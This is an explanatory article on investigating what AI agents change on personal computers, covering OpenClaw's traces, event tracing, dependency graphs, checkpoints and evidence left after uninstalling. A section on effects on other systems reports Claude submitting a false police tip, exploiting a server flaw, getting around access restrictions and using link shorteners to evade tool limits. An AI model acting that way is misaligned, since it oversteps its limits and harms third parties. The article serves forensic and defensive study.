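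Most of the traces were in a hidden folder in the user's home directory.

| Trace | What an investigator can learn | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, their results and any reasoning the model provider returned | Someone can edit the files |
| Old configuration files | Earlier settings, and roughly when they applied | They give only an approximate history |
| Scheduled jobs and their run history | What the agent was due to do, when it ran and the outcome | They cover only OpenClaw's own scheduler |
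| Memory and instruction files | Facts about the user, and standing duties | Usually only the current version remains |
| Register of subagents, the helpers that the main agent starts | Each helper's task, start and end | OpenClaw may remove entries after about an hour |
| Runtime logs | The start and end of each tool call, and sometimes the available tools | OpenClaw deletes files more than 24 hours old |

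The transcripts are the most detailed source. Each tool call has an identifier that links it to its result, and a shell command's result may include its exit code and running time. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so an investigator can still read it.

The runtime logs provide a check on the transcripts. If a tool call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. This check is usually available for only about a day, because OpenClaw deletes older logs. It does so early in its start-up, so an investigator who launches the agent could erase them. Examining a copy of the disk is much safer.

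Gruber and Hilgert could not recover the full context the model received, because OpenClaw does not store it. Investigators can rebuild part of it from the transcript, which contains any memory file text that the agent read or edited with its file tools. They will miss any changes the owner made to the same file in a text editor.

Transcript labels can also be misleading. When the main agent gives a subagent a task, the subagent's transcript labels that instruction as coming from the "user". An investigator who doesn't trace the session back to its parent might blame a person for an instruction that the model wrote.

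#### One request, two possible traces

The same request did not always change the same files. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a text file of things the agent should check periodically. The choice depended on the context the model received.

Both files are in OpenClaw's folder, so an investigator who lists only the operating system's scheduled tasks would find neither. An investigator who checks OpenClaw's scheduler but doesn't know about HEARTBEAT.md could find an empty job list and wrongly conclude that the agent had no reminder to send. Investigators have to check every place where the model could have put a reminder, whereas the code of conventional software normally determines the location, so they can learn it once.

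Configuration files, stored credentials and the folder layout stayed the same between runs, but the model's choice of tools and the notes it wrote to memory varied. A catalogue of file locations is therefore still useful, and Gruber and Hilgert published one along with a program that combines the traces into a timeline.

The experiments covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and concentrated on OpenClaw's own files. They did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic. The study is good evidence that state comparison can find an agent's records, but it did not measure how many of the agent's other changes to the computer the method would catch.

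### Recording events as they happen

Event tracing, the method behind AgentSight, records program starts, file changes and network connections as they happen, so it captures some of what happens between disk images. Linux's built-in audit system can also do this, as can Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool for Windows.

In the example, a trace of the second tool call might contain these events:

1. At 14:05:01, the agent's shell starts the installer.
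2. At 14:05:09, the installer starts the package manager, a program that adds and removes software.
3. Between 14:05:10 and 14:05:31, the package manager writes 214 files.
4. At 14:05:33, the installer opens the shell profile and writes to it.

The investigator now knows that the installer changed the profile and that the agent had started the installer 32 seconds earlier. The investigator could not have learned either fact from the disk images. A trace would also show the temporary copy of the customer list, which was created and deleted between images.

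Most traces leave out the data a program writes. The fourth event shows that the installer wrote to the profile but not what it wrote, so the investigator still needs the two versions of the file. Some programs change files through memory mapping, which lets a program treat a file as part of its working memory. A recorder that logs only ordinary write requests can miss those changes.

A recorder such as AgentSight, which follows only the agent and the programs it starts, would miss the nightly backup because the operating system's scheduler starts it. The task file links the backup to the agent, since the agent's shell wrote the file and the scheduler later read it.

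### Tracing a change back to its cause

A dependency graph records connections of that kind. Its points are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its arrows show which could have influenced which. An arrow runs from a process to each file it writes and each process it starts, and from a file to each process that reads it.

Samuel King and Peter Chen used such graphs to investigate break-ins in *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003). Their system, BackTracker, starts from something suspicious and works backwards through the events. Suppose the laptop's owner notices an unexplained upload at 02:00 the next morning. The trace contains these events, among many others:

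| Time | Event | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 14:09 | The agent's harness starts a shell | Harness to shell |
| 14:09 | The shell writes the task file | Shell to task file |
| 18:30 | The owner opens the task file in a text editor without saving it | Task file to editor |
| 02:00 | The scheduler reads the task file | Task file to scheduler |
| 02:00 | The scheduler starts the backup program | Scheduler to backup program |
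| 02:00 | The backup program uploads data | Backup program to cloud service |
| 02:05 | The backup program reads a settings file | Settings file to backup program |

BackTracker would follow the arrows backwards from the upload to the backup program, the scheduler, the task file, the shell and finally the harness. It would leave out the text editor because the editor only read the task file and did not affect the upload. It would also leave out the settings file because the backup program read that file five minutes after the upload, too late to have caused it.

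King and Chen tested BackTracker on real attacks against computers they had set up as bait. In each case it identified how the attacker had got in and the steps from there to the suspicious file or process. Recording the events slowed a demanding workload by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day. The tests covered human intruders and the programs they ran, so the results do not show how well BackTracker works on an agent that has legitimate access and does dozens of unrelated jobs in one session.

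BackTracker also needs a starting point, so someone must notice the upload before an investigator can trace its cause. State comparison can help by listing changed files, each of which an investigator can trace backwards.

#### Why the graphs grow too large

An arrow in the graph means only that one thing could have influenced another. This matters little for a program that reads one file, writes one file and stops. But a program that runs all day may read thousands of files, and the graph has to treat each one as a possible influence on everything the program wrote later.

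Suppose a harness reads a file, writes a file and repeats this 200 times. The first write could depend on one earlier read, the second on two and the last on 200. The number of possible dependencies is

`1 + 2 + … + 200 = 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100`

If each write depended only on the file read just before it, 200 of these would be genuine, or about 1%. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion. It gets worse when another busy program, such as a search indexer, reads one of the agent's files, because everything the indexer writes afterwards is added to the graph of possible consequences.

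King and Chen reduced their graphs with filters that, for instance, ignored files many programs read but attackers seldom use to gain control. The filters cut some graphs from thousands of points to a few dozen. An attacker who knows the filters can try to hide among the ignored files, so investigators may need to vary the filters.

In 2013, Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu proposed another remedy, a system called BEEP that divides a long-running program into units, typically one iteration of its main loop. A web server's response to one visitor then no longer appears to depend on every earlier visitor. This approach seems well suited to an agent, since each tool call is a natural unit.

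An instruction planted in a web page at step 10 can cause a deletion at step 20 through the model's context, without passing through any file. A graph that treated each tool call as separate would remove this true cause along with the false ones. A better graph for agents would include the context as something that each step reads and extends. That brings back many of the possible dependencies, but the investigator can at least test the likely ones by rerunning the step without the suspicious text.

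### Undoing one change and keeping later work

A dependency graph can also help repair a computer. Suppose that at 16:00 the owner adds a shortcut to the shell profile that the installer changed at 14:05. Restoring the copy from 14:00 would remove the installer's line, but also the owner's shortcut.

Taesoo Kim and colleagues at MIT addressed this problem in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010). Their system, Retro, keeps earlier versions of files and a detailed graph of events. To undo an unwanted action, it restores what the action directly changed, then reruns the legitimate actions that the change affected. In the example, it would restore the profile from 14:00 and repeat the owner's edit. Retro skips actions whose inputs are effectively the same as before, which saves a lot of work.

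In tests on ten attacks, Retro could often repair the system without a person's help. Depending on the workload, it made the computer take 35% to 127% longer to do the same work and produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of records a day. Storage is cheaper now, but few laptop owners would accept the slowdown.

A model may produce different tool calls on a second run, so a version of Retro for agents would probably have to repeat the recorded calls without rerunning the model, and ask the owner when a call no longer made sense.

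No version of this method can take back a sent email. Retro handles effects outside the computer with compensating actions, such as telling a person what would have been different. In the example, the emailed report exposed private file names, and the best available compensating action is probably to send a second email.

### Six changes and where to look for them

The table shows state comparison and event tracing applied to the laptop, assuming the owner has a snapshot from 14:00 and the recorder covered the whole computer, not only the agent's processes.

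| Change | State comparison | Event trace | Other evidence | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted folder | Lists all 3,100 missing files | Time of deletion and the process responsible | Harness's log | Yes, from the snapshot or a backup. Without either, recovery often fails on solid-state drives |
| Changed shell profile | Shows the new line | Shows that the installer wrote to the file | None in the harness's log | Yes, by deleting the line |
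| Installed package | Lists 214 new files | Links them to the installer | Package manager's log | Mostly, though uninstalling may leave settings behind |
| Scheduled task | Shows the new task file | Links the task to the agent and to later backups | System log of each run | The task, yes. What it has already done, not always |
| Stored token | Shows the new file | Shows the write and a connection to the service | Cloud service's list of active tokens | Only by cancelling the token at the service as well as deleting the file |
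| Emailed report | May show a copy in a local mail folder | Shows a connection to the mail server | Mail provider's log and the recipients' inboxes | No |

The profile is the change the owner is most likely to miss, because it isn't in the harness's log and the computer works normally afterwards.

The comparison and the trace become less useful the longer someone waits to look. After a week of normal use, thousands of other files will differ from the 14:00 snapshot. The package manager's log may then be the quickest way to identify the 214 new files, since it lists installations by date. Staeves and colleagues point out that traces left by the operating system can survive when other records are missing.

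### What checkpoints leave out

Several coding agents have an undo feature, usually based on checkpoints, which are saved versions of files that the user can restore. Checkpoints are convenient when the agent has rewritten a document badly, but they don't reliably show everything the agent changed.

Anthropic added checkpoints to its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025, and said they covered the model's own edits but not the user's edits or changes made by shell commands. The documentation gave deleting, moving and copying files from the command line as examples of changes that checkpoints could not reverse. When the model uses the file-editing tool, the harness can identify the file about to change and save the old version first. To do the same for a shell command, it would have to determine in advance which files the command and any scripts it runs would touch.

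In the laptop example, the agent made all six changes through shell commands, so checkpoints of this kind would not reverse any of them, including the deletion.

Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, took broader snapshots in 2025. If the user turned checkpoints on, it used the version control program Git to save the whole project folder before making an approved file edit. A snapshot could restore a project file that a later shell command damaged. But shell commands did not trigger new snapshots, so the latest one could be out of date. Snapshots could also miss downloaded packages and files containing passwords, which developers commonly set Git to ignore, and the shell profile, which is normally outside the project folder.

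An owner can cover the entire disk by running the agent in a virtual machine and saving the machine's state beforehand. Returning to that state restores the deleted folder and the original profile, and removes the package and the scheduled task. It also erases every other change made since, including the owner's work on the machine. It deletes the file that the owner could have used to discover the token, but the token still works at the cloud service. The owner should therefore copy the disk before rolling back the machine.

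### Effects on other people's systems

On the evening of 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, and described seeing someone who matched a description on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

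| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip at 11:27 p.m. | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |

The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. So an investigator who searched only for breaches of the written rules might have overlooked the tip.

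The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it was labeled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Those records were independent of Anthropic and showed that the tip had arrived and what had happened to it. But the police had no reason to look for it, and it was written as if by a witness. Anthropic knew that its model was visiting websites but took ten weeks to find this visit. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

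The lasting change was in the website's records, so comparing disk images of the computer that ran the model would have helped little. An investigator needs the address, the time and the submitted text from the agent's side to know whom to ask and what to ask for.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups such cases into four categories: Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can check little of that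 assessment.

Different actions call for different evidence. If the agent ran commands on someone else's server, only the server's owner can compare its disk before and after. If it followed a shortened link, a log that keeps only the requested address won't show which page the agent reached, so the recorder should also save the final address.

#### Searching the transcripts

Finding such effects can mean searching a great many transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for more serious cases, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company used AI agents to help search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff noticed that the search had missed a set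 of runs with internet access. One of those runs, from January, contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which is better evidence than the first search gave. The result still depended on the scan selecting the right 2% and on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of itself.

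Anthropic published that result on 9 September and discovered the false police tip 19 days later. The two findings are compatible, because the company considers the tip and similar cases much less severe than the break-ins. But a false tip can waste police time, so the police might rank them differently. A search for the worst incidents can miss the ones that matter to a particular outsider.

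## What evidence and side effects remain after an agent is uninstalled

Engineers build flight recorders to outlast the aircraft, but uninstalling an agent from a personal computer may delete its record while the computer it changed keeps running. Unlike a wrecked aircraft, that computer can still cause damage. For example, a scheduled task that the agent created can run again the same night, when there may be no log left to show where the task came from.

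### Removing OpenClaw

Much of what remains after uninstalling OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, depends on the owner's choices. According to the October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Uninstall*, the uninstaller lets the owner choose which of four parts to remove, and the owner removes the command-line program separately.

| Part | What it contains | Does the uninstaller remove it? |
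|---|---|---|
| Gateway service | The background process that receives messages and runs tools | Yes, by default |
| State | Settings, stored credentials, session history and OpenClaw's own scheduled jobs | Only if the owner selects it |
| Workspace | The agent's instruction and memory files, including facts about the user | Only if the owner selects it |
| App | The Mac application | Only if the owner selects it |
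| Command-line program | The `openclaw` command | No |

An owner who accepts the uninstaller's default stops the agent but keeps its history and credentials. Keeping them helps an investigator but may surprise someone who wanted to end the agent's access to their accounts. If the uninstaller cannot remove the service, it leaves the state and workspace alone and reports that the removal is incomplete.

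Deleting the files by hand has a different result, because the default workspace is inside the state folder and is deleted with it. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Uninstall* listed deleting the workspace as a later, optional step, but an owner with the default layout would already have deleted it by then. The current version advises owners to first move any workspace they want to keep.

Other files can survive even after the owner deletes the default folder. Each additional profile has its own state folder, and a workspace or settings file may be elsewhere on the disk. If the gateway runs on another machine, the session history is on that machine. Gruber and Hilgert found the runtime logs in the system's temporary folder, which the removal instructions do not mention. OpenClaw normally deletes logs more than a day old when it starts, so after it is uninstalled, the last logs may stay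 until the operating system clears the folder. Many systems do so at a restart, which is a good reason to copy the disk first.

The locations of session records also change between versions. Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3, which kept each session in its own text file. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the August release put sessions in a database and added shared cloud sessions. An investigator using the older list of files could miss the newer history, and deleting a local folder may not delete a cloud copy.

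#### A service that outlives its program

OpenClaw's instructions include a separate procedure for a gateway that keeps running after the `openclaw` command is gone. This can happen because a package manager installs the program's files, while the operating system separately stores an instruction to run the gateway in the background. On Windows this instruction is a scheduled task, and macOS and Linux have equivalent service managers.

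Removing the package deletes its files but leaves the instruction to launch the gateway at startup. A gateway that is already running has much of its code in memory, so it can continue for some time without the files. After a restart, the operating system will try to launch it again, which may fail if the files are missing. The leftover instruction is evidence that someone had set the agent up to run permanently.

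### How long Claude Code and Codex keep their histories

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also keeps its data separate from the program. The basic removal steps in Anthropic's *Advanced setup* leave a `.claude` folder in the user's home directory. Deleting this folder is a separate step that erases the settings, permissions and session history. If the user still has Anthropic's desktop app or one of its code editor extensions, that software will recreate the folder, so finding it does not prove that Claude Code itself is still installed.

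Local transcripts of most Claude Code sessions have a default retention limit of 30 days. Claude Code normally keeps transcripts regardless of age if the user started or last continued the session in the desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, unless the user sets a limit.

Claude Code itself deletes transcripts after 30 days. If the owner removes only the program, and no other installed copy deletes them, the remaining transcripts should stay on the disk indefinitely. Keeping the agent could therefore destroy more evidence than uninstalling it. For example, a transcript from 1 June would normally be gone by mid-July if Claude Code were in regular use, but could still be there if the owner had removed the program on 2 June.

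OpenAI's Codex began as a coding agent and gained the ability to operate Mac applications in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that Codex saves session transcripts on the computer by default. Users can turn this off or limit the size of the history file. If they set a limit, Codex drops the oldest entries first, much as a flight recorder overwrites its oldest data.

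Someone who signs in to ChatGPT may have another copy. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* explains that chats stay in the account until the user deletes them, so removing the app alone does not delete them. OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security, safety or legal reasons or has already separated the contents from the account for training. The user cannot recover a deleted chat, even through customer support. In a dispute, OpenAI might therefore still have evidence that the user no longer has.

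Some records disappear much sooner. Computer History, an OpenAI feature for the Mac, records a person's interactions with the computer and turns them into text files that Codex can use as memory. According to MacStories, OpenAI says it deletes the underlying event files after 48 hours. After that, an investigator would find the model's summary but not the events it was based on.

### Four kinds of remainder

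Besides files such as these, an agent can leave behind changes to other software, still-valid access to remote services, and traces that the operating system keeps.

| Remainder | Example | Usual effect of uninstalling the agent | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files | Transcripts, memories and settings | Depends on the owner's choices | Often the only record of the request and the model's proposed actions |
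| Changes to other software | A line in a shell profile, a browser extension or an installed package | Removes some changes made by the agent's installer, but usually none made during tasks | Shows the change, but often not who made it |
| Remote access | An API key or a connected email account | Deletes the local copy at most | The service may list when someone created and last used it |
| Operating system traces | Logs of installed packages, scheduled tasks and running services | Usually leaves them, and may add an entry for the removal | Shows that a program ran, and when |

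Even the agent's installer can change other software. OpenClaw's installer may add lines to the user's shell profile. The instructions explain how to remove only those lines, because the profile may contain settings for other programs.

Add-ons can also leave records behind. The uninstaller for claude-mem, an add-on for Claude Code, removes the add-on's hooks (commands that the agent runs automatically at set points) from Claude Code's settings but keeps its memories and compressed transcripts. Someone who deleted all of Claude Code's own history might still have a condensed version of it.

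Of everything that remains, remote access is the most serious risk to the owner's security. When a user connects an agent to an email account, the service usually issues a token that gives the agent access without the password. Like the cloud storage token in the laptop example, it still works after the owner deletes the local copy. Other copies may well exist in Claude Code's transcripts, which are unencrypted and contain any credential that the agent reads from a file or that a command prints.

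*Privacy & Data Handling*, the documentation of a plugin that connects the coding tool OpenCode to ChatGPT, gives separate steps for deleting the local token file and then revoking access in ChatGPT's settings, which immediately invalidates the tokens. OpenClaw's official removal instructions have no step for revoking remote access, but an unofficial guide, Remote OpenClaw's *How to Uninstall OpenClaw Completely*, adds one after the uninstaller has finished.

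Operating system traces vary by platform. Windows, for example, keeps lists of the files a user recently opened with each program, and these can remain after the program is uninstalled. Such traces help establish that an agent was present and active at a certain time, but they rarely contain the user's request.

### Identifying a removed program from fragments

Investigators may be able to identify an agent even after the owner has deleted all its files, because a computer normally marks a deleted file's space as free without immediately clearing the contents. New files gradually overwrite the old data, but pieces can survive in sectors, the small blocks in which a disk stores data.

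In *Inferring Previously Uninstalled Applications from Residual Partial Artifacts* (2016), Jones, Khan and colleagues tested whether leftover fragments of files could reveal which programs someone had removed. They compared virtual machine states to find the files that 16 Windows programs created during installation, use and removal, then hashed each 512-byte sector of these files. After discarding sectors that also appeared in a clean copy of Windows or had little distinctive content, they had a catalogue of about 7.9 million hashes from 20,239 files.

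To examine a disk, they hashed its sectors and looked for matches in the catalogue. Each program received a score. For each of its files, they divided the number of matching sectors, m, by the file's total number of sectors, n, and then averaged the results over all F files:

`score = (m_1/n_1 + m_2/n_2 + … + m_F/n_F) / F`

Suppose a program has three files of 10, 100 and 1,000 sectors, and the disk still has all of the smallest, half of the middle one and none of the largest. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 50%, although only 60 of the 1,110 sectors survive. The measure gives small files a lot of weight, which helps when a few distinctive ones remain.

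The researchers installed, used and removed one, two or three programs on each of eight test disks. The method ranked every removed program above any program that had never been on the disk. In the five tests with one program, the removed program's best score was between 21% and 57%, and none of the others scored more than 4%.

A harder test used disk images from a staged 2009 office investigation in which people used four computers for about a month. Someone installed Advanced Keylogger on one computer and later removed it. After five more days of use, 24 sectors (about 12 kilobytes) still matched parts of eight of the program's files. The score was 22%, high enough to suggest that the keylogger had been installed.

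The method also made apparent mistakes. It suggested that three of the computers had contained Apple's Safari browser, but two of them had Apple's QuickTime and software updater, which probably shared files with Safari. It also gave too low a rank to a program that was on one computer, probably because the catalogue held a different version. This error could be common with agents, since their developers release new versions so often.

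In *Improved Decay Tolerant Inference of Previously Uninstalled Computer Applications*, Adegbehingbe and Jones (2019) built a fuller catalogue of the same 16 programs. The earlier researchers had kept only files with a suitable keyword, such as "firefox", in their name or location, which lost some useful evidence. Adegbehingbe and Jones instead ran an identical, untouched virtual machine alongside each test machine and removed changes that appeared on both, since these were background activity. On the keylogger computer's last image, the new catalogue matched 308 sectors and the old one matched 20, four fewer than the 2016 paper had reported.

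Finding more sectors makes the method less vulnerable to overwriting, but doesn't show that the method raises fewer false alarms. The percentage scores usually fell because the larger catalogue also gave each program more sectors to match. Adegbehingbe and Jones left a better scoring method for future work.

These results are old and come only from Windows XP, Vista and 7. Many solid-state drives now erase deleted data in the background, often soon after the operating system marks the space as free. According to IDIA (2020), a George Mason University institute where Jones worked, a deleted file may vanish at once or leave fragments for months or years. Jones (2017) listed the operating system, the hardware and how people use the computer among the reasons for this variation, so nobody can give investigators a general deadline.

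None of these experiments involved an AI agent. The method should in principle work on an agent's program files, which are the same for everyone who installs a given version. It could not identify a transcript, because each transcript is unique and no catalogue could contain its hashes in advance. A match would therefore suggest that the agent had been on the computer without showing what it did there. Jones and colleagues likewise described a match as raising the likelihood that a program had been present, and left proof to other evidence.

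### The laptop after the agent has gone

The owner in the disk-space example might well remove the agent the next morning, after discovering that "old-projects" has disappeared. If the owner deletes the program and all its data, and has no snapshot, outside record or copy at the model provider, all six changes still remain.

| Change | State after removal | Remaining evidence | What the owner can no longer establish |
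|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted folder | Still missing | An old backup, if there is one | Who deleted it, and when |
| Installed package | Still there | The package manager's log dates it to 14:05 | Who started the installer |
| Changed shell profile | Still has the extra line | The line refers to the backup program | When the line appeared, because the owner's own edit at 16:00 replaced the file's last-modified time |
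| Scheduled task | Still runs at 02:00 | The task file from 14:09 and the system's log of each run | Whether the agent or the owner created it |
| Access token | Still valid | The cloud service's list of tokens, and the copy in a file | Whether the agent copied it anywhere else |
| Emailed report | Still in the recipients' inboxes | The mail provider's log | Why the model included private file names |

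The timestamps are useful circumstantial evidence. A package was installed, a token created and a task scheduled within four minutes, and a system log may show that the agent was running then. But the agent used the owner's account, so the logs do not distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's. They could have if the agent had its own account.

The explanation for the deleted folder is probably lost for good. The transcript contained the owner's request and the model's proposed command. Without it, the owner can't tell whether the model misunderstood the request, followed a planted instruction or did what the request literally asked. The owner may remember the wording, but the agent's vendor has no reason to accept this as proof.

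The scheduled task survives because the agent used the operating system's scheduler. If an OpenClaw agent had put the backup in OpenClaw's own scheduler, removing the gateway service would have stopped it. If the model had written the backup into HEARTBEAT.md, the text file of periodic checks, nothing would act on it after the removal. But if the owner kept the workspace and later reinstalled OpenClaw with it, the new agent might resume the backup.

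### Keeping evidence through a removal

Four measures would help, and each preserves something different.

**A copy on another machine** preserves the history. Codex can send events from each run to a log collector at an address the user chooses, but this is off by default. The events include approvals, refusals and part of each tool's output, but they omit the text of the user's requests unless the user turns that on. An owner who left that setting off would not have the request that led to the deletion. Codex ignores export settings in a project's folder, so a downloaded project can't redirect the log. But the harness writes these events, so the copy will have the same omissions as the original.

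**An inventory of changes** would tell the owner what to clean up. *Clean uninstall*, the documentation for Senkani, another Claude Code add-on, describes a removal command that can list what it will delete before it acts, including the entries Senkani added to Claude Code's settings. OpenClaw's uninstaller offers a similar preview. Neither is meant to cover what an agent did during its tasks. A fuller inventory would record each lasting thing the agent created, with its location, the time, the tool call responsible and a way to undo it. For the laptop, it would include the token and the scheduled task, but it would probably miss the change to the shell profile, because the installer made that change without a separate tool call.

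A final state comparison could find the profile, but the owner would need file hashes from before the agent was installed and should make the comparison before running the uninstaller. Ordinary use changes many files, so it would be more practical to compare only the places where a change can keep having effects, such as start-up programs, scheduled tasks, shell profiles, browser extensions and installed packages.

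**A signed removal report** would combine the results. For the laptop it might contain:

- Removed: the agent's program, background service and stored credentials.
- Still on this computer: the backup package, the line in the shell profile and the task that runs at 02:00.
- Needs action elsewhere: the cloud storage token created at 14:08.
- Cannot be reversed: the email sent at 14:11.
- Session history: exported to the owner's external drive, with its hash.

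OpenClaw's uninstaller reports partial failures, but neither its instructions nor Claude Code's describe a report of this kind. A signature would not make the report true or complete, and if the signing key were on the owner's computer, the owner or the agent might be able to sign a false report. An outside service could hold the key and add the date, but it would still depend on the uninstaller for the contents.

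The inventory is probably the best place for developers to start. It is small, it helps owners who have no dispute with anyone, and it makes the other measures work better. Nobody appears to have tested any of the four measures on an agent that was then uninstalled. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine how long OpenClaw's traces last.

### Deletion, evidence and the home computer

A person who uninstalls an agent has good reasons to want its history deleted, because it may contain passwords and private messages. Anthropic recommends a shorter retention period to reduce this exposure. A rule requiring owners to keep everything would leave a large amount of sensitive data on millions of poorly protected computers.

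The agent may have affected other people, and they may find out late. Anthropic took 72 days, more than twice Claude Code's default retention period for transcripts, to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a similar tip came from a home user's agent, the transcript could be gone before anyone knew to ask for it.

Much of this conflict comes from treating all of the agent's data the same way. Live credentials have little value as evidence once the service has a record of them, so an uninstaller should help the owner revoke them immediately. The inventory contains far less private material than the transcripts, so keeping it for a year would pose little privacy risk. Screenshots and full transcripts are harder to handle, so an uninstaller could ask about them separately and offer to export an encrypted copy before deleting the originals.

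In a workplace, an administrator can hold that copy. A home computer's only administrator is its owner, and every possible holder of the copy has a drawback.

| Holder | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Keeps control of private data | Can lose, edit or delete the copy |
| The agent's vendor | Can store it reliably without any effort from the owner | May be the other party in a dispute, and would collect a great deal of private data |
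| The maker of the operating system | Can record agents from different vendors | May sell an agent too |
| An independent storage service | Has less interest in the outcome | Costs money, and the owner has to set it up |

The most reasonable arrangement is for the owner to store the encrypted contents somewhere other than the computer, and for an independent service to hold only an anchor. The owner could then delete the history but could not pass off an altered version as the original. If the owner deleted it, someone harmed by the agent would have to rely on the records of the service where the harm occurred. That loss of evidence seems acceptable for most household uses, but less so for an agent that handles other people's money or medical records.

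Because the copy is meant to document the agent's actions, it must also be stored out of the agent's reach. The agent can access an external drive that is always plugged in or a cloud folder that the owner's browser is signed in to.
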